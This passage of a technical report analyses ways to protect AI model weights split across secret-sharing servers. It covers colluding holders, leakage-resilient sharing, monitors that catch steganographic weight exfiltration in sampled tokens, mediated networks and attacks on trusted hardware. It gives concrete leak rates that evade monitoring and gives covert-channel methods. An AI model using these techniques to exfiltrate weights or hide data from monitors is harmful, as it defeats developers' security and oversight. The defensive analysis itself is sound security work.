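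A share can also be much easier to send than its size suggests. To reduce the amount of data it has to deliver, a developer might send server A a random 128-bit *seed* and let it generate its share with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random string into a long random-looking one. Server B gets the weights minus that share. Server A can then give away its terabyte share by sending the 16-byte seed, which takes about an eighth of a second at 1 kbit/s. Its operator could also read the seed over the phone as 32 hexadecimal characters. With five additive shares, four could come from seeds, and their holders could give all four to the fifth holder in 64 bytes.

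A bandwidth limit therefore protects only shares that their holders cannot compress. The developer can still generate a share from a seed, but has to give the holder the expanded share and keep the seed secret.

Encrypted copies create the same problem. Rinberg and colleagues note that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights only needs to smuggle out a small key. Likewise, if server B's operator got an encrypted backup of server A's share, a 16-byte key would be enough to recover the share.

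### Leaking one weight at a time

With ordinary sharing, colluders can benefit from a transfer before it is complete. Server B recovers one more weight for every eight bits that server A sends. At 1 kbit/s, that is 125 weights per second, or about 11 million per day.

A small fraction of a model's weights is usually not much use alone, but the colluders can choose which weights to send first. If the developer started from a public model and trained a small add-on of 20 million weights, the colluders may need only the add-on. Sending it takes less than two days at 1 kbit/s.

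Refreshing the shares does not interrupt the transfer. Suppose A sends 200 on Monday and B recovers the weight 77. On Tuesday the servers refresh their shares to 250 and 83. B already knows this weight, so A sends its current share of the next one. Both operators could also copy their shares on the first day and work from those copies for years, since limiting the channel between them does not limit what they store.

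### Running the model over a slow line

Colluders who only want to use the model need to send much less. If both servers know the input to a layer, server A can send B its share of the layer's output, and B can add its own share to get the full output. B can then compute the nonlinear steps directly and send A the input to the next layer. The servers can skip the slow protocols for comparing hidden numbers because they are not hiding these numbers from each other.

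By a rough count, a typical model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers would need about 6 megabytes of such traffic per token. That is less than a thousandth of the 7 gigabytes in a share. At 1 Mbit/s, a token would take about 50 seconds and a 300-token answer about four hours. At 1 kbit/s, each token would take more than half a day. A limit that delays the theft of a large model for months can therefore still allow colluders to get a few forbidden answers from a small one. (After roughly 1,200 tokens, they would have sent as much data as a whole share.)

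### Shares that reveal nothing until most of the bits arrive

Cryptographers have designed secret sharing for colluders who can exchange only a limited number of bits. The simplest version hides one bit in two long random strings. The secret is 1 if the number of positions where both strings contain a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For example:

- Server A holds 10110010.
- Server B holds 11010110.

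Both strings have a 1 in the first, fourth and seventh positions, so the secret is 1. If A sends the first half of its string, B finds two matches there, but the secret also depends on the sixth and seventh bits of A's string. B does not know those bits, so it still has only a 50% chance of guessing the secret. A might send a computed summary instead, but theorems about this function show that even a summary must grow in proportion to the string's length. With ordinary sharing, B needs only one bit from A to recover a one-bit secret.

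*Intrusion Resilient Secret Sharing* (Dziembowski and Pietrzak, 2007) presents an early scheme of this kind. It is designed for viruses that can compute anything on an infected machine but cannot send out huge amounts of data. The shares are artificially long, and the secret stays hidden as long as the attacker retrieves somewhat less data than the length of the shares and corrupts machines in at most *k* − 1 rounds.

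The limit on rounds makes this scheme poorly suited to stopping dishonest operators. The share holders recover the secret by exchanging *k* short messages, and two colluding operators can exchange the same messages over a slow line. An extension lets the dealer send short shares, which the holders expand. This works against a virus that arrives after the expansion, but a dishonest holder could give away the short share.

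*Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing Against Colluding Parties* (Kumar, Meka and Sahai, 2019) covers groups that pool some shares freely, and models the leak as a *bounded collusion protocol*. In each round, any group of up to *p* share holders may combine their shares, compute a message from them, and post it on a public board. The groups can change and overlap, and each message may depend on all earlier ones. The secret stays hidden as long as the board contains at most μ bits, a limit the developer chooses in advance. Kumar and colleagues note that this can also hold against an attacker who knows some shares completely, provided those shares alone could not recover the secret. This matters here because each colluder knows its own share.

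If recovery takes *t* shares, *p* must be smaller than *t*, because *t* holders who pool their shares freely can compute the secret. For example, if any three of five holders can recover the weights, the scheme could allow any two to pool their shares, but not three.

The drawback is the length of the shares. For a secret of *k* bits and *n* share holders, each share grows by about

*k* × log *n* × (μ + log(1/ε)) × 2<sup>O(*p*)</sup> bits,

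where ε is the small advantage an attacker may still have. Suppose the developer wants to withstand a leak of 1 kbit/s for a year, so that μ is about 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. Ignoring the other factors, sharing a terabyte of weights in this way would take about 32 billion terabytes per holder.

Encrypting the weights and splitting only the 128-bit key would take much less storage. By the same formula, each holder's share would be about 500 gigabytes. Like the snitching scheme, this suits a model that nobody is using better than one in service. To release the model, the developer would have to open a fast line, because even honest holders would need to exchange more data than the permitted leak.

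The limit μ also applies to the total over the life of the shares, and refreshing them does not restart the count for operators who keep old copies.

### Can MPC run on such shares?

An MPC protocol can inherit protection against leaks from the sharing scheme it uses, as *Leakage-resilient Secret-sharing Against Arbitrary Bounded-size Leakage* explains. But the scheme must also support multiplication, which requires the number of shares needed to recover the secret to be less than half the number of holders.

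Ordinary polynomial sharing supports multiplication, and recent theorems show that it can withstand very small leaks. *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) proves that it hides the secret when one bit leaks from each share, provided that recovery takes at least 48.9% of the shares and there are enough holders. To support multiplication as well, the threshold must lie between 48.9% and 50%. The smallest group that can have such a threshold has 47 holders, any 23 of whom can recover the secret, and the theorem may require many more holders.

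Polynomial sharing can withstand larger leaks at higher thresholds, but this hardly helps in practice. The bound in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) grows with the logarithm of the number of holders and reaches one bit per share only at about 280 trillion holders. Both results also assume that the attacker sees only the leaked bits, but a colluding holder sees its own share in full.

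*Bounded-Communication Leakage Resilience via Parity-Resilient Circuits* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2016) studies the setting closest to two servers running a model. A client splits a secret input between two cloud servers, both infected by viruses that can exchange at most *c* bits. Standard protocols fail here because the servers hold shares of every intermediate value, and the viruses can recover any one-bit value by exchanging a single bit. Identifying one token of a model's answer takes about 17 bits, so colluding servers could read a 300-token answer in about five seconds at 1 kbit/s.

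Goyal and colleagues prevent this in three steps:

1. They encode the input and rewrite the computation as a circuit that works on the encoding. An attacker who learns whether the number of 1s in any chosen set of intermediate values is odd or even learns almost nothing about the input.
2. The two servers run this circuit on shares with an ordinary protocol.
3. A theorem extends the protection from these odd-or-even tests to any conversation of *c* bits. Such a conversation can increase the attacker's advantage by a factor of at most 2<sup>*c*/2</sup>.

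For example, to withstand 1,000 bits and keep the attacker's advantage below 2<sup>−40</sup>, the circuit must limit the advantage from an odd-or-even test to 2<sup>−540</sup>.

If the original computation has *s* logic gates and depth *h* (the longest chain of gates that must run one after another), each server's work is roughly *s* + *ch* + *c*<sup>2</sup>. The protection therefore adds fairly little work as long as *c* is no larger than the square root of *s*. If a multiplication takes about 300 gates, generating one token with a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2 trillion gates. That puts the limit on *c* at about 1.4 million bits, which colluders could exchange in 24 minutes at 1 kbit/s. Protecting against a year of communication at that speed would make the *c*<sup>2</sup> term about 500 million times as large as the original computation.

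The construction also covers only a single computation. When a service answers many prompts with the same stored weights, colluders get a new chance to leak information about the weights in every run. Goyal and colleagues leave this continuous case open for their method. Earlier constructions without special hardware withstand bounded leaks, but they need many servers. None of the systems described so far for running language models on shares uses this kind of protection, and the overhead makes it unlikely that any will soon.

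### Checking the model's answers

A developer can restrict most outgoing traffic, but a service has to send answers to its users. A corrupt server could alter these answers to pass hidden information to an accomplice outside. Rinberg and colleagues studied this threat for a server that holds a complete model. Their defence limits how much information the server can hide in its answers.

The defence relies on a model's random choices being repeatable. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to the candidates' scores and picking the highest. The noise comes from a seed, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have sent. The result can vary, because processors round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, and this can change which token is picked when the top scores are close. In the experiments,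 about 2% of tokens could change in this way.

The system works as follows:

1. A gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the answers at random and checks them with its own copy of the model. It can check all the tokens of an answer in one pass, which is several times as efficient as generating them.
3. It estimates how likely honest rounding differences are to have produced each token, and labels the token safe if this is likely enough. Other tokens count as suspicious if they were among the model's top few candidates before the noise, and as dangerous if they were not.

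The accomplice can learn only from choices that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts only one token at a position, that position carries no information, and if it accepts two, the position carries at most one bit. The sum of these limits bounds how much the accomplice can learn, however the attacker encodes the data. Random checks can also find rare tampering. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

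Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity remained available to an attacker. With a terabyte of outgoing text per day, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which matches these times only if it means gigabytes.)

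It is unclear how many false alarms this would cause, because the abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, or 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1%. At 0.01%, about one such answer in 20 would contain a false alarm.

The defence also assumes that the checking server, the logs and the seeds are trustworthy, and that no other channel exists, so it does not stop operators who exchange disks. With split weights, the checker also needs a complete copy of the model, which splitting was meant to avoid. The developer could keep this copy offline, or give the checking to a second group of share holders, which would require another slow MPC run. Replays might match more closely than in ordinary systems because MPC uses whole numbers, although some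 protocols add small random rounding errors.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single answer looks unusual. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) collect evidence across many answers while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts.

The monitor first measures how often answers in honest traffic contain a wrong token. It does this separately for seven levels of closeness between the two leading candidate tokens, because rounding seldom changes the choice unless the two are close. For each level, it keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer.

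Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a wrong token at some level. At the monitor's highest setting, such an answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For honest traffic, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. Allowing for errors in the initial measurements, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

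This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and equipment stay the same as in the initial measurements, so an attacker could undermine it by choosing unusual prompts.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated streams of 250 answers. It raised no false alarms. It detected every attacker who did not know the seed, usually within 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can limit the changes to close decisions, where honest errors also occur, and is much harder to detect:

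| Model | Median answers until alarm, seed unknown | Highest leak tested, seed known (bits per token) | Streams detected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

The two models in which the attacker hid best also made more honest errors in decisions that were not close. Both models send each token through only some of their parts, so a small rounding difference may change which parts they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because four models are too few to test it.

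They also tried the classifier from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it labeled dangerous. It missed every attacker who did not know the seed, but raised alarms on at least 98% of honest streams. The original paper left open how to combine the labels of many tokens, so this tests one simple way of using the classifier. The false alarms are not surprising, because even at the lower of the two published false-alarm rates, 250 honest answers of 500 tokens each would contain about 12.

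At 0.0304 bits per token, a rate that went undetected, leaking a terabyte through a service that sends a terabyte of text per day would take about three years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks can still reveal small secrets. Leaking a 128-bit seed would take about 4,200 tokens, or nine answers of 500 tokens each.

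## What a mediated deployment for weight shares would need

To separate two share holders with a mediator, a developer would have to ensure that they could communicate only through the mediated network for as long as the weights were worth stealing. The design below applies the 2012 construction of Alwen and colleagues to a small language model. That application and the estimates of traffic and cost are inferences. Nobody appears to have built such a system for a large model.

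### One query through two sites

Suppose two organisations run site A and site B, and each site holds one additive share of a model with 7 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, each share is 7 gigabytes. Each site's only network cable leads to the mediator. The client, who queries the model, also connects only to the mediator. The developer splits the weights, prepares the random masks for the multiplications and authorises prompts, but takes no other part in the runs.

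The simplest mediator would send the input to both sites and add up what they return. If the weight is 77, split modulo 256 into 200 and 133, and the input is 3, site A returns 88 and site B returns 143. The mediator adds them and gets 231. But it also knows the input, so it can divide 231 by 3 to get the weight, and after enough queries it would have the whole model.

In the 2012 construction, the mediator handles only masked numbers, and the sites do not see even those:

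1. The client gets a signed permit from the developer for one run.
2. The client enters the prompt and the permit into a secure two-party computation with the mediator. The mediator ends up with commitments that it cannot open.
3. Site A enters its weight share and its masks into another two-party computation, and the mediator enters the messages that have arrived for A so far. The computation works out A's next message and gives it to the mediator alone. Site B does the same with its own share.
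4. At a fixed time, the mediator passes each message to its imaginary copy of the other site, and the next round begins.
5. After the last round, the client gets the answer in a final two-party computation. The sites get an empty reply.

In the ordinary protocol, both servers see the masked values 27 and 240 when they multiply 77 by 3. In this design, no one but the mediator can see them, and it cannot recover 77 from 27 without the mask, 50.

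Whoever prepared the masks does know that number, and 27 + 50 = 77. A mediator that also prepared the masks, or worked with the party that did, could rebuild the model without help from either site. The developer is the safest choice to prepare the masks because it already knows the weights.

### What the mediator has to enforce

The three properties that Alwen and colleagues proved necessary (isolation, randomness and programmability) each translate into demands on the equipment.

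Isolation rules out every other path between the sites, including shared services. If both sites download software updates from the same server, for example, site A can slow the server down with extra requests, and site B can measure the delay.

The mediator also has to remove signals from the size and timing of its own traffic. In their 2009 protocol, Alwen and colleagues assume that all messages of the underlying protocol have the same length, and that the round number alone determines who sends next. The mediator should start each round at a fixed time and treat a late message as an abort. Otherwise, site A might signal one bit per round by answering early or late. If a token takes 640 rounds, or 20 for each of 32 layers, that would be 640 bits per token.

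Answers need a fixed length too. If they can range from 1 to 300 tokens, an outside accomplice can send a site about eight bits per prompt by choosing prompts according to the length of their answers, which is enough to send a 128-bit key in sixteen prompts. Padding every answer to 300 tokens closes this channel, but a 40-token answer then takes more than seven times as long as it would without padding.

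A mediator that only forwarded messages on schedule would still fail, because it would add no randomness of its own. In a typical model of this size, the linear layers take in about 750,000 numbers per token. At 64 bits each, site A sends about 6 megabytes of masked numbers per token. Because the masked numbers look random, site A could send pieces of its weight share instead. Site B would read them, and the client would get nonsense. Four ruined answers of 300 tokens each would be enough to transfer the whole share.

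Limiting the speed of the connection would not help much either. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) rely on hardware that caps outgoing traffic. They point out that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the building. Split weights do not meet that condition. If the cap were low enough that a 7-gigabyte share took a year to send, honest sites could produce about three tokens a day.

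In the full construction, site B receives only fresh commitments, so the stolen data never reaches it.

To make the mediator programmable, the developer has to give it the exact plan of one model's computation, including the number of layers, the size of each message and the order of the senders. Every new model needs a new plan. Anyone who can install a plan can also open a channel between the sites, so at least two people should have to approve each change.

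The sites, not just the mediator, have to check the permits, because otherwise a dishonest mediator could submit its own prompts and use the model as much as it liked. The check can take place inside the two-party computations, which would produce no message without a valid signature from the developer.

None of these rules stops share holders from pooling what is on their disks, so the developer would also have to load each share into sealed hardware that computes with the share but never releases it.

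### Staff, backups and deliveries

Suppose the network is perfect, but the shares are on ordinary disks and the staff go home in the evening. An administrator from site A could copy the site's share to a portable disk and give it to an administrator from site B after work, and nothing unusual would appear in the mediator's logs.

The shares can also meet without any contact between the two sites:

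- **At creation.** Before the split, one machine holds the whole model, and anyone who controls that machine can keep a copy.
- **In transit.** A courier who carries both disks has both shares. The developer can prevent this by encrypting each share for one particular device.
- **In backups.** If both sites store unencrypted backups with the same cloud company, that company has the model.
- **During repairs.** A contractor who services both sites can take away a faulty disk from each.

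The sites need regular deliveries of random masks, since even a short run of the system by Ma and colleagues uses at least 69 gigabytes of key material. If the developer sends this material on disks, the sites should destroy the disks after use and never send them back, because a disk that looks empty could easily hold a 7-gigabyte share.

Thiergart and colleagues describe what strict control of people might look like. Nobody may bring phones, cameras, microphones or other wireless devices into the rooms that hold the weights. At least two people must always be present, and only staff at the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort. The company re-vets these staff every 13 months and restricts what they may do after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough against the most capable states, and they list government involvement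 as an open question.

These rules protect an organisation from its own employees. When the weights are split, the organisation itself may be the thief, and two employees of site A who watch each other both work for site A. Posting a guard from site B at site A would put the two organisations in daily contact, which the design is supposed to prevent. The guards would therefore have to come from the developer or another party that holds no share.

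### A star network under physical control

The most direct way to isolate the sites is to put them in guarded buildings and control every cable. This would stop direct network messages, smuggled disks and phone calls from inside, but the staff could still talk after work, so it protects the shares only if nobody can carry the shares out.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows how much construction this involves. A facility built to it is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The building needs shielding against radio leaks, filtered power and double doors at every entrance. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Cables that leave the secure zone run through hardened conduits with alarms.

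The standard does not fit two share-holding sites well. It requires each isolated zone with access to the weights to be inside a single building, and it forbids direct network connections between such zones. Any data above the traffic limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A mediator between the zones might satisfy the ban on direct connections, but a model split across them would exceed any useful traffic limit each time it produced an answer. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

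A computer with no network connection can still leak some information. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) measured a channel that works by switching USB power on and off, and compared its speed with earlier results. The table lists the highest rate for each kind of signal and adds the time needed to leak a short key or a whole share.

| Signal and year of study | Highest rate | 128-bit key | 7 GB share |
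|---|---|---|---|
| Processor heat, 2015 | 8 bits per hour | 16 hours | 800,000 years |
| USB power, 2026 | 1 bit/s | 2 minutes | 1,800 years |
| Internal loudspeaker, 2023 | 20 bit/s | 6 seconds | 89 years |
| Radio from USB data lines, 2016 | 640 bit/s | 0.2 seconds | 2.8 years |
| Current in the power line, 2019 | 1,000 bit/s | 0.1 seconds | 1.8 years |

The rates come from experiments under different conditions, and the receiver usually has to be close by. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, the antenna touched the cable. Shielding, filtered power and a ban on phones should eliminate most of these receivers. The attacker must also already control the computer, which is easy for a dishonest operator unless the hardware keeps the operator out.

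Whole shares are fairly safe from such leaks, but the seed of a share or the key to an encrypted backup could leak in seconds.

### Attested hardware that holds the shares

Sealed hardware addresses the problem of operators pooling their shares outside a guarded network, because it keeps each share from its own operator. Two operators could still talk by phone, but they would have no shares to exchange.

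Current products use *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), areas of a processor that encrypt their memory and block access from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. A TEE can issue an *attestation*, a signed report that identifies the code it is running. The developer would send a share only to a device with a valid attestation.

An operator with physical access can defeat this protection cheaply. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they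 could forge attestations. They ran programs on a graphics processor without any protection and still passed Nvidia's check.

They also extracted keys from software running on AMD's latest server processors. The similar WireTap and Battering RAM attacks had worked only on older DDR4 memory, as SecurityWeek reported, while this one works on DDR5. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system kernel as well as access to the hardware. The operator of a share-holding site already has both, though someone breaking into a data centre may find them difficult to get.

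Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a trustworthy data centre. That helps customers who trust the data centre, but a developer splits weights because it does not fully trust the companies that run the sites.

Two protected machines may not be twice as hard to break as one, because a key from one broken machine can sign a false report about any other. If the developer checks only whether the signature is valid, a thief could pose as both sites and receive both shares. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which the developer accepts only processors on a list. This would stop the impersonation, but each operator could still attack the listed processor in its own building.

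Encryption alone also doesn't guarantee that a share stays intact. *Tessera* (2026), a design that decrypts weights on their way into an accelerator chip, leaves out protection against tampering on the memory bus, so an attacker there can flip bits of the encrypted weights undetected. If this flipped the top bit of site A's share, the share would change from 200 to 72 and the weight from 77 to 205. Site B could not detect the change. The design also doesn't cover leaks through power use or electromagnetic radiation.

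*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger hardware called a *secure weight module*. It would put a complete AI accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure that stores the weights and accepts only requests to run the model. This would be hard to build because existing security modules protect much simpler chips. Estimates for developing the tamper resistance alone range from 18 months to four years, and the whole module is probably several years from production.

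Even a perfect module would not stop someone from training a copy of the model on the model's answers, and Gekker and colleagues call preventing this an open problem for many uses. If the modules worked perfectly, the developer could put the whole model into one. Splitting it between two modules from different manufacturers would protect it if a thief managed to open one.

### Reverse firewalls at each site

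Each site could have its own reverse firewall instead of sharing one mediator. A reverse firewall is a gateway that re-randomises one party's messages without learning that party's secrets. A different company could run each firewall.

This arrangement improves on a single mediator because a message from site A to site B passes through both gateways, so hidden bits in its random parts survive only if both are dishonest. A dishonest gateway also learns no more from an honest site than an eavesdropper on the line would.

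But a gateway that refreshes an encrypted number does not change the number. Suppose site A is meant to encrypt a masked value but instead encrypts its weight share, 200. Both gateways refresh the encryption, and site B still decrypts it and reads 200. To prevent this, site A would have to prove, without revealing the number, that it encrypted the correct one. The gateways would have to check these proofs and replace them with new ones, since the proofs could also carry hidden bits. The gateways would then be doing much of a mediator's work.

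Gateways also cannot affect data that bypasses them, such as data sent over a second cable or carried out on a disk. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for AI data centres would still let a site choose which numbers to send. No one seems to have published measurements of reverse firewalls around a language model that runs on shares.

### What each message would cost

The estimates in this table assume 640 rounds per token, a delay of 10 milliseconds on every link and lines that carry 10 gigabits per second. The first row shows two directly connected sites. The traffic counts only the linear layers, so the real figures would be higher.

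| Role of the mediator | Traffic per site and token | Time per token for messages | Can site A choose what site B reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 MB | 6 seconds | yes |
| Forwards messages on a schedule | 6 MB | 13 seconds | yes |
| Refreshes encrypted numbers | 48 MB | 13 seconds | yes, through the numbers |
| Runs the full construction | about 32 TB | about 7 hours | no |

Forwarding doubles the delay because each message crosses two links instead of one. The wait for a 300-token answer would rise from about half an hour to about an hour. Refreshing increases the size of each number from 8 bytes to about 64 because the number is encrypted. If the mediator needs 100 microseconds per number, one processor core would take 75 seconds to process each site's traffic for one token, and 64 cores would take just over one second.

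The full construction requires so much communication because a site must not see the numbers it multiplies by its weight share, so all of its multiplications have to happen inside the two-party computation with the mediator. One token takes about 2 trillion logic gates. With *garbled circuits*, a standard general-purpose method for two-party computation, some gates require no communication and the others require about 32 bytes each. If half the gates require none, each site exchanges 32 terabytes with the mediator per token. That is about 50 gigabytes per message, which would otherwise average 9 kilobytes.

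A specialised protocol could do far better. Each site could use Beaver triples to carry out multiplications with the mediator, as two servers do in ordinary systems. Each of these two computations would then resemble an ordinary run of the model on shares, so the total work would be at least twice the usual amount. Checking every message would add more work, and nobody seems to have designed such checks for a language model.

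*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system, in which an attested virtual machine masks a user's data before a cloud provider's graphics processors multiply it by the weights. This reduced the share of tokens that an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34%, without changing the model's answers. Masked numbers can pass back and forth at a practical speed, but the provider holds all the weights in one place instead of splitting them among several holders. Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider follows the protocol, and they exclude physical attacks.

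Organising a mediated service might be as hard as building it. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers alone cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. Here the developer, two site operators and the mediator would all have to agree to a service much slower than an ordinary one.

### Why not let the mediator host the model?

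If the developer can find a party it trusts with all the traffic, that party could instead host the whole model at full speed. Alwen and colleagues answer the general form of this objection with fallback security, which keeps the parties' inputs private even if the mediator is dishonest.

A host that turns dishonest, or that a thief breaks into, loses the whole model at once. A dishonest mediator cannot rebuild the weights unless it also has the help of both sites:

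| Dishonest parties | Can they rebuild the weights? |
|---|---|
| Mediator alone | no, but it can stop the service |
| Mediator and site A | no, because site B's share stays hidden |
| Sites A and B, with no outside channel | no |
| Sites A and B, with an outside channel | yes, unless sealed hardware holds the shares |
| Mediator and both sites | yes, because the mediator can carry the shares |

The table assumes that the developer prepares the masks honestly, and it does not cover what the model's answers reveal. If the mediator colludes with site A, they can also disrupt runs and make it look as if site B had quit.

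The proofs cover a mediator that is completely honest and one that may do anything. A real mediator would more likely fail only partly, for example by replacing the contents of messages but letting timing differences through. Alwen and colleagues suggest that one could study resources with such intermediate guarantees, but they do not do so.

Fallback security explains why a mediator is safer than a single host, but it does not show that mediation is the best use of a trusted party. The developer could instead give that party a third share. Suppose the weight 77 is split into the shares 200, 100 and 33, which add up to 333, or 77 modulo 256. If sites A and B pool 200 and 100 over any channel, every value of the weight remains equally likely. If the third party colludes with site A, they still lack site B's share.

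If the weights are split into three shares, a thief always needs all three parties, whereas with a mediator and two shares, the two sites are enough once they find a way to communicate. The third party would have to store a share and take part in every run, but a mediator in the full construction already does at least as much work. The mediator could also hold a weight share itself, since the 2009 protocol by Alwen and colleagues lets it contribute its own input. Isolating the two sites would then be a second barrier in case someone stole the mediator's share.
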